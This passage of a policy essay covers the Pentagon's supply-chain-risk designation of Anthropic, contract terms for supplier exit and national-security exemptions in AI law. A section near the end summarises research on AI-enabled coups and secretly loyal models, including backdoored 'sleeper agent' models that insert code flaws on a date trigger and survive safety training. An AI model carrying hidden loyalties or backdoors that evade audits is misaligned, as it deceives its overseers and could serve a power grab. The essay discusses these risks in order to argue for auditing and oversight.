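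The designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The designation does not ban those products from the rest of the federal government. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the delay gives Anthropic no relief because no court had suspended the designation.

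Whether a contractor can use Claude depends on who the work is for. A company that makes both airliners and fighter jets can use Claude to answer questions from airlines, but not to write the maintenance software it delivers with the jets. The California ruling therefore protects Anthropic's commercial and civilian business, while under the Washington ruling Anthropic loses most of its military business. The department could have ended its own purchases from Anthropic without designating the company.

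### Four ways to put pressure on a supplier

An agency that can't get the terms it wants has several ways to respond, with very different consequences.

| Means | Legal basis | What the government gains | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The contract's termination clause | Freedom to buy elsewhere | The agency pays for work already done and has to replace the model |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Removal of the supplier from contractors' defense work too | Contractors have to rebuild products, and unrelated customers take fright |
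| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Continued supply from an unwilling company | A legal fight over the terms, and help from engineers who don't want to give it |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Control over sales abroad | Foreign customers, including allies, may lose access |

Ending the contract is the natural response to a disagreement over terms, but the supplier's model may still reach the department inside other companies' products. The department made this argument in California, although Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Lin pointed to ordinary rules that restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has formally barred. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial items, which might include Claude, so the department's concern has some basis. But the department could add a term to each contract forbidding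 the contractor to use a particular model, without declaring the supplier a security risk.

The designation did much more damage than a lost contract would have. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. These are the company's own figures. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

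In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professionals from discussing how the technology could go wrong. The department should worry about this because it depends on developers to tell it where their models fail. A developer that has watched a rival lose business after raising doubts may keep its own doubts to itself.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which is straightforward for a factory making ammunition. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it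 does not sell Claude without the two limits. The government could have replied that it already had the model and only wanted permission to use it. Forcing Anthropic to train a new version that refused less would have been a much bigger step.

Export controls are a poor tool for this kind of dispute. They restrict what a company sends to foreigners, so they can hurt it financially without giving the military any new use of the model. The controls reported on June 12, 2026, ended on June 30, too soon to show their long-term effect on a supplier.

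### Essential or dangerous

On February 24 Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as essential to national security or as a threat to it. A supplier can be both, though Lin considered the two positions inconsistent and counted this against the government. A country may depend on a factory whose owner it distrusts, and the more it depends on the factory, the more it has to fear from the owner. It also made sense for the president to allow six more months of use, because suddenly removing a model the government relied on could have been more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

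The remedies are harder to reconcile. A department that really expected Anthropic to poison its next model would be foolish to force the company to deliver one, and it would not tell the company, the day after designating it, that a new contract was close. The government also remained interested in Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model.

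The simplest explanation is that officials wanted the product but disliked the terms. That is an ordinary commercial position, and the government may bargain hard for better terms. The America First Policy Institute supported the designation and thought Lin gave too little weight to operational uncertainty, but it accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

### The cost of leaving

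The department missed its September 1 deadline, set at 180 days, for removing Anthropic's products. By Michael's count, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10, after 189 days. At that pace, the move would take 210 days and finish on October 1. That estimate may be optimistic, because people often leave the most difficult systems until the end of a migration.

The litigation explains less of the delay than one might expect. Lin's injunction restored the situation as of February 27 but expressly allowed the department to change suppliers, and the second designation stayed in force throughout. Most of the work was probably technical: finding every place where contractors had built in Claude, testing a replacement and teaching people to use it.

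The dispute also hurt contractors. Trade associations told the district court that their members had lost contracts and seen partnerships frozen, and that they faced having to re-engineer products without clear guidance on what to do where Claude had already contributed to the work. Contractors that stopped using the model would still have the code it had helped write, and nobody had told them whether they could keep it.

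Civilian agencies could go on using Claude. In October 2026 the General Services Administration made an agreement with Anthropic, eight months after suspending the company's models on USAi. A civilian office with no interest in autonomous weapons has little reason to care about the terms that Anthropic and the department disagreed on.

### Terms for a separation

Most of this damage came from the government and the supplier having no agreed way to end their relationship. A contract for a model that an agency will rely on should settle four things in advance.

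The first is notice, and the 12 months that the sample clause requires after a breach would suit any departure by the supplier. Moving the department's classified work looked likely to take at least 210 days. A full 12-week review of a replacement before the move would bring the total to 294 days, or nearly ten months, leaving about two months for unexpected delays. The agency can stop using the model whenever it likes, so it needs no matching obligation to continue, but it should pay the termination costs set out in the contract.

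During the notice period, the version in service should keep running under the existing terms. The supplier may not disable it or weaken its performance, and the agency may not start using it for things the contract forbids. Continued service is easy to guarantee where the agency has a copy that the supplier can't reach, as with Claude Gov. If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud, it also has to promise computing power, security fixes and cleared staff until the period ends. The 12 months could run out at a terrible time for a department at war, so the head of the agency should be able to extend the period once, by six months, with written notice to Congress. The permitted uses would stay the same during the extension.

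Someone neutral needs to settle disagreements about what a limit means. Disputes over ordinary federal contracts can already go to boards of contract appeals or a specialized court, but these can be slow, and the prototype agreements that the department often uses for AI may leave disputes to its own officials. The two sides could instead choose a retired judge with a security clearance when they sign the agreement, and require a decision within 30 days of a dispute. The agency would suspend the disputed use until the judge decided, unless its head had invoked an emergency exception. The judge would interpret the contract but have no say over operations.

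A neutral judge could not have resolved the Anthropic dispute, though, because both sides understood the limits and the department wanted different ones. The contract needs to say that if the parties can't agree on new terms, the old ones continue until the contract ends.

Finally, a supplier that refuses new terms should lose the work and nothing more. This promise is the hardest to write because an agency probably can't give up by contract a power that Congress gave it for emergencies. Nor should it try, since a supplier might actually be hiding a backdoor. One department also can't bind the president or other agencies. But it can agree not to treat an openly stated limit, public criticism or a refusal to sign as evidence of a supply-chain risk. It can also promise that, before any designation, an official who took no part in the negotiations will assess the risk, and the supplier will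 see the unclassified evidence and have 30 days to answer. If officials found signs of covert tampering, they could isolate the model at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the department was for two years and up to $200 million. If it had contained these terms, Hegseth could still have demanded all lawful uses in February 2026, and Amodei could have refused. The two limits would have stayed in place while the department moved its work to other suppliers, which would have taken until about October, much as it did anyway. Anthropic would have lost the agreement, and every other agency and contractor would have decided for itself whether to use Claude. The department could still have barred Claude from its contractors' defense work through their contracts.

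## Deciding how far security agencies should be exempt

Contract terms last only as long as the contract, and the next defense secretary can ask for different ones. A safety law would last longer and cover every supplier, but the main AI rules in Europe and the United States leave out much of what armies and intelligence agencies do.

### The EU's exemption

Lawmakers can exempt an agency, a computer system or a purpose. Exempting a whole spy agency is simple, but it covers the agency's payroll software as well as its codebreaking. The United States exempts particular systems, so the exemption's reach depends heavily on how officials classify each one. The European Union exempts purposes, so the law can apply to a model when it is used for one task but not when it is used for another.

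Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) notes that member states tried in 2021 to put almost the same wording into a law on communications privacy.

Because the EU AI Act's exemption includes the word "exclusively", a supplier cannot escape the Act by also selling to an army. Recital 24, which explains the exemption, omits the word, but under it a company must still comply if it sells a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one. The words "in so far as" keep the army's own use outside the Act even when the Act covers the product.

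Suppose a company sells one general-purpose model to a hospital and an army, and both use it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells the same product to both | Yes, to the company |
| The hospital sorts emergency patients with it | Yes, and the Act classes this use as high-risk, so the strictest duties will apply once they take effect |
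| The army sorts wounded soldiers with it | No, although the company built the product for civilians too |
| The company tunes a separate version for the army alone | Not to that version as a system; the position of the model underneath is less clear |
| Army medics use the tuned version on civilians after a flood | Yes, and the army has to make sure that it complies |

The fourth row is uncertain because Article 2(3) mentions AI systems, while the Act puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. In the last row, the army would have to bring a system up to civilian standards during a flood. It would do better to keep the hospital's version for relief work.

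The exemption is harder to apply when police reuse a military model. If a customs force borrows a navy's shipping model to choose which containers to search for drugs, the recital brings the model within the Act, even if the loan is temporary, and makes the customs force responsible for compliance. The force would need training and test records that the navy may have classified or never compiled. It could also claim that the search is a national security matter, and few outsiders could dispute this.

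The EU's Court of Justice tried to limit that kind of claim in its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, which held that the national security exception covers only what governments do by themselves. EU rules apply when a state makes private companies help in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act exempts national security activity regardless of who carries it out, so Vogiatzoglou argues that it contradicts the court, whose case law ranks above ordinary legislation. That argument may not be decisive, because the court was deciding how far existing privacy law reached, whereas the AI Act's legislators could arguably have chosen not to regulate military AI at all. The court has not yet ruled on this question.

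Data protection law still limits the exemption in practice. Vogiatzoglou says an intelligence agency remains bound by EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights if its model runs on records that internet companies collected.

The court also tried to distinguish national security from public security, which is ordinary police work. Vogiatzoglou reads the court as saying that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. A supplier can't apply that test when it sells a model, because it doesn't know what threats its customer will face.

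### The Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international human rights law, and it does not cover national defense at all. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify because the Council's European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. Someone harmed by an intelligence agency's AI in Europe could therefore still bring a human rights claim, but would first have to find out that AI was involved.

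The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the US government's rules for civilian AI, which exclude national security systems. These are mainly computers for intelligence work, military command, weapons or classified information. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set separate rules for these systems from October 2024.

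The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer someone's religion, politics, ethnicity or similar traits from biometric data alone
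- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning
- remove the human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons

The list was weaker than it looks. The second and third items forbade only what was already unlawful, and the word "solely" narrowed the first considerably. But the rules on immigration decisions, AI-only intelligence reports and nuclear weapons restricted uses that an agency's lawyers might otherwise have approved.

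For "high-impact" uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency had to test the system in a realistic setting and abandon it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Where practicable, someone who had not worked directly on the system also had to evaluate it. That person could be the agency's own chief AI officer, so the agency did not need an outside audit.

The White House rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance" in NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026. NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the rescission almost certainly covers it, because officials wrote it to carry out one section of the 2024 memorandum.

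The replacement is much more general. It bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The governance policy, a classified annex and the updated autonomous weapons directive were all due by September 3, but there is no public record that either the policy or the directive has been issued.

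This leaves a gap, though some protections probably remain. NSPM-11 directs agencies to revise their own rules after the new guidance comes out, so some rules they adopted under the 2024 framework may survive for now. Congress also declared in its defense act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The ban on inferring people's emotions has no obvious backing of that kind. The new policy may restore some of what was lost, because NSPM-11 calls for it to match OMB's civilian rules as closely as is appropriate.

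Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the administration becoming more careful. Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change.

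Horowitz is right that both memorandums emphasize human responsibility. But the loss of the list matters, because a rule against unlawful surveillance doesn't prohibit anything the law allows. An all-lawful-uses clause has the same problem.

### The case for exemption

Some civilian safety rules would be harmful if governments applied them unchanged to secret work. Such rules often require a developer to register its system, publish information about it and explain decisions to the people affected. A public register entry for a model that detects submarines would reveal to an enemy navy that the model exists, and an explanation of how it classifies sounds would help that navy avoid detection.

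Speed matters too. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said his agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and a base under attack can't wait 12 weeks for new defensive software.

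In a memorandum of September 28, 2026, on defenses against drones, Hegseth addressed that problem by speeding up safety and legal reviews rather than granting an exemption from them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of getting the information they need. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, sign an explanation for every refusal, and issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is manageable. An AI safety law could adopt most of these measures.

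The possibility that rivals will accept no limits at all is a serious argument for exemptions on the battlefield, but not for domestic work. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." If only one side's drones need a person to approve each shot, that side may lose within seconds. But an American agency that declines to profile its own citizens gives China no military advantage.

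Armed forces also have their own law. The EU AI Act justifies its military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the better framework for lethal force. Product safety law requires manufacturers to prevent injuries, which makes little sense for a missile. The law of armed conflict instead requires that the target be lawful and that the expected civilian harm not be excessive. But most security work happens in offices, often in peacetime, and the law of armed conflict does not cover a model that picks which employees to investigate as possible spies.

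The government's argument that suppliers' limits are undemocratic also applies to regulators. In NSPM-11, the White House describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from voters to the people who carry out a mission. A regulator that could halt a weapon would not answer to voters. Horowitz supports accountability through the chain of command but says it works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many trust this White House to do so. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out that the memorandum leaves open who decides what is lawful. He would give the task to Congress, which is also elected. A safety law that Congress passed for the Pentagon would also be a form of democratic control of the military.

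Civilian law would affect military AI even under a complete exemption, Cheverton (2025) argues in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She describes three ways this can happen. First, rules on general-purpose models change the products suppliers offer, and an antitrust case could break up a supplier. Second, judges who interpret civilian law may decide who is liable when a military system causes harm outside combat. Third, someone in the supply chain has to pay for compliance, including when the defense version of a product must meet a different technical standard.

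One of her examples complicates the secrecy argument. A public register that omits every military system could still help an enemy if it describes the commercial model those systems use. In another example, a law restricts AI in policing, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost of developing surveillance tools that intelligence agencies also want.

Cheverton concludes that defense officials should help write civilian rules instead of relying on exemptions, and should adopt civilian standards and testing tools where they fit. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defense customers, sponsored the paper, and a supplier has an interest in building one product to one standard. The advice still seems sound, and it weakens the case for full exemption, because an agency that stays out of civilian regulation still bears many of its burdens without influencing the rules.

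### Harms on record

The clearest evidence about exempt and secret systems comes from cases that did not involve modern AI.

Secrecy can leave a simple error uncorrected for years. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form that asked him to mark the watchlists on which Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, should *not* appear. He put her on the no-fly list by mistake, and police handcuffed her at San Francisco's airport in January 2005. She sued, the government repeatedly invoked state secrecy, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. A judge confirmed it the following year. A model that made the same mistake while screening thousands of names could cause many such cases, and most of the people affected would never get to trial.

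Tools also move from secret work to ordinary policing. Cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone tower to locate nearby phones, were first used by the military and intelligence agencies. Local police then bought them under agreements with the FBI that required secrecy, even in court. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used one about 4,300 times. Software is easier to pass on than hardware, and current policy, NSPM-11, tells agencies to make customized AI available for several missions where possible and to set up exchanges for models and data.

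Governments have used security powers against domestic opponents as well. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret program, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. More recently, governments bought the phone spyware Pegasus for use against terrorists and serious criminals. The Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had used it to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus scandal as a precedent for governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight.

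In each of these cases, the number of people available to do the work limited the damage. It is unknown how far AI has already relaxed that limit inside secret programs.

There is much less evidence that suppliers will spread weaker safeguards. A company that removes refusals for an army could reuse the method, or the model, for other customers. The Pentagon's draft contract with OpenAI shows demand for such models, but there is no public case of a defense version's looser safeguards reaching civilians. Stricter safeguards could also spread from civilian products to security agencies. Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers serving both police and intelligence agencies in Europe will need two versions, and that a separate one for national security might not be profitable. Suppliers might then sell the compliant version to everyone.

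### AI-enabled coups and secretly loyal models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might be able to seize power without anyone else's consent. This has no historical precedent, because anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

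The paper describes three routes. A head of state or company chief could openly order AI systems to obey him instead of the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appeared to serve the whole government while favoring one person. Or a few people could keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons that nobody else could match.

Secret loyalty is the route that matters most for exemptions, because it works only if testing fails to detect it. A company executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy could train one into a model, which would then behave normally until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. If developers used that model to help build the next one, it might pass the loyalty on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want audits that look for hidden loyalties, rules against AI assistance with coups, and wider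 access to the strongest models, so that officials outside one small group can check what that group is doing. An agency with a full exemption could refuse the audits and keep the models to itself.

Researchers have demonstrated part of the mechanism a secretly loyal AI model would need. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. But the researchers planted it deliberately, and reacting to a date is far simpler than serving one person's interests through many unforeseen situations. No public evidence shows a secretly loyal model in any army, and no coup so far has depended on AI.

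Skeptics can add that armies still consist of people, so a plotter using today's models would soon need soldiers' help. That safeguard may weaken over time, because a military with more machines has fewer people in a position to refuse. On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems to the whole US military. The command is not evidence of bad intent.

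The argument raises a difficulty for both sides of the procurement dispute. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a plainly criminal order. A model that almost never refuses would have no equivalent, so demanding minimal refusals removes one possible obstacle to a coup. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority exercised for a "lawful objective," which leaves room for a model to refuse to help arrest members of Congress but doesn't require it to. However, the memorandum's ban on suppliers secretly changing or disabling a model protects against a coup led by a company. Emil Michael's fear of backdoors and the critics' fear of a disloyal president are both reasons to have people from more than one institution search each model for hidden loyalties, including models that an agency builds for itself.

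### The nuclear weapons precedent

The United States has already let a security agency supervise its own dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and judged the safety of its own plants. In 1974 Congress created an independent regulator for civilian reactors, but its authority did not cover the weapons plants. Those plants eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which continued to regulate their safety itself.

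The plants contaminated large areas. At Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium, 177 underground tanks held about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, and the department suspects that 67 of them have leaked. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment to improve detection of Soviet plutonium plants. The amount was hundreds of times what later escaped in the Three Mile Island reactor accident. People living downwind learned of the release only in 1986. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

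The department also argued that environmental law did not bind it. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee disagreed, ruling that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, which had lost huge quantities of mercury, had to obey the hazardous-waste law.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. It has five expert members, no more than three from one party. The board can enter sites, demand documents, hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. Its staff have security clearances, and it publishes its resident inspectors' weekly reports, which shows that regular public reporting on secret weapons plants is possible.

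But the board can't fine anyone or shut a plant. It makes recommendations, and the energy secretary has to publicly accept or reject them and explain any rejection. The board doesn't oversee the navy's reactors.

The board's record is fairly good. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation and began to strengthen the building. The board did not prevent every accident. Workers at Los Alamos packed a drum of waste with the wrong kind of cat litter, and in 2014 it burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, closing the repository for nearly three years. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to information and sites by order. Congress reinforced the board's right of access the following year, which was easy because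 the right was already in statute.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Neighbors and state inspectors can measure radiation that spreads beyond a site, but they have no similar way to detect a mistaken watchlist entry. The board oversees a few fixed sites that change over decades, while an agency can copy a model in minutes and replace it within weeks. Nuclear engineers already had civilian standards and well-understood physics when Congress set up the board, and AI has neither. The board also deals only with accidents. It has no say in whether the country should build a weapon or where to aim it, whereas much of the dispute over AI is about permitted uses.

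The lesson about incentives carries over best. The people who ran the weapons plants had deadlines for making plutonium and nobody outside to tell them that the waste mattered. An office that has to deploy a model within 30 days is in a similar position.

### Four designs for an exemption

The table applies four possible designs to the shipping model.

| Design | Rules for the shipping model | Who checks | Closest existing example | Main weakness |
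|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Only the agency's own rules and general law | The agency | The AI Act's treatment of purely military systems | Mistakes stay with the people who made them |
| Parallel classified regime | A separate binding standard, part of it secret | Cleared inspectors from outside the agency | The nuclear safety board, though it can only recommend | The inspectors may become too close to the agency |
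| Recorded waivers that expire | The normal rules, minus any that an official has suspended for a limited time | Whoever receives notice of the waivers | The waivers in the 2024 framework | Renewal can become automatic |
| Full coverage with secret procedures | Every civilian rule, with sealed files and cleared inspectors | The civilian regulator | Hazardous-waste law at a secret air base | Some civilian rules don't fit military work |

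Full exemption is the cheapest option and suits a weapon that will only fire at incoming missiles. It is a poor fit for the shipping model because customs officers and police could use the same software.

A parallel regime lets lawmakers write rules that fit national security work. The 2024 framework was a weak version of such a regime, because the agencies supervised themselves and a president could end it alone. If Congress wrote a list of prohibited uses and an inspector's right of access into law, a later president would need Congress to remove them.

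How far a waiver exempts an agency depends on its terms. Under the White House framework of 2024, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safety practice for one system, for up to a year at a time, by giving written reasons. The officer could not waive any of the framework's nine prohibitions. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days, and large departments had to publish the number of waivers each year.

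The Department of Homeland Security has since adopted a much looser version. Its revised directive, which covers the department's intelligence units, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS," according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. She must document her reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver requires no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. The directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring. In the month it took effect, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency says it will check any AI used in that work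 against the directive, and there is no public evidence that it has sought a waiver.

Stricter terms are workable, because the Trump administration uses them elsewhere. NSPM-11 lets an agency keep buying from a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but the exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House within 30 days. Members of Congress have drafted a similar rule for weapons. According to a summary by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI policy, the defense secretary would have 30 days to tell Congress about any waiver of the autonomous weapons directive, including the reason and the expected duration.

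An exemption with an expiry date can still be renewed year after year. The hazardous-waste law lets a president exempt a federal site for one year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it. President Clinton used this power in 1995 for the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, after workers sued over the burning of toxic waste, and later presidents kept renewing the exemption. Publishing the number of renewals would at least show when they have become routine. If an agency renews 11 of its 12 AI waivers every year, either the rule is wrong or the agency has stopped trying to meet it.

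The Groom Lake exemption is a better model than it first appears because it was narrow. It lifted only those waste rules that would have forced the Air Force to reveal classified information to people without clearance. The base still had to handle its waste lawfully, and environmental inspectors with clearance could still visit. A similar AI exemption would let an agency keep its test results unpublished but still require it to run the tests.

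The best design probably varies with the use. Civilian rules could fully cover ordinary office work and anything that affects people inside the country, with secret procedures, since the rules fit that work reasonably well and the people it harms have the least chance of discovering an error. Intelligence analysis abroad and targeting need a parallel regime in statute, because civilian product law was not written for them. A commander facing a new threat could get a waiver within days, for up to a year, with notice to Congress. The navy's shipping model would fall under the parallel regime while it summarized reports from foreign ports, and under the civilian rules from the day customs officers borrowed it. The navy should therefore keep its test records in a form civilian inspectors could use.
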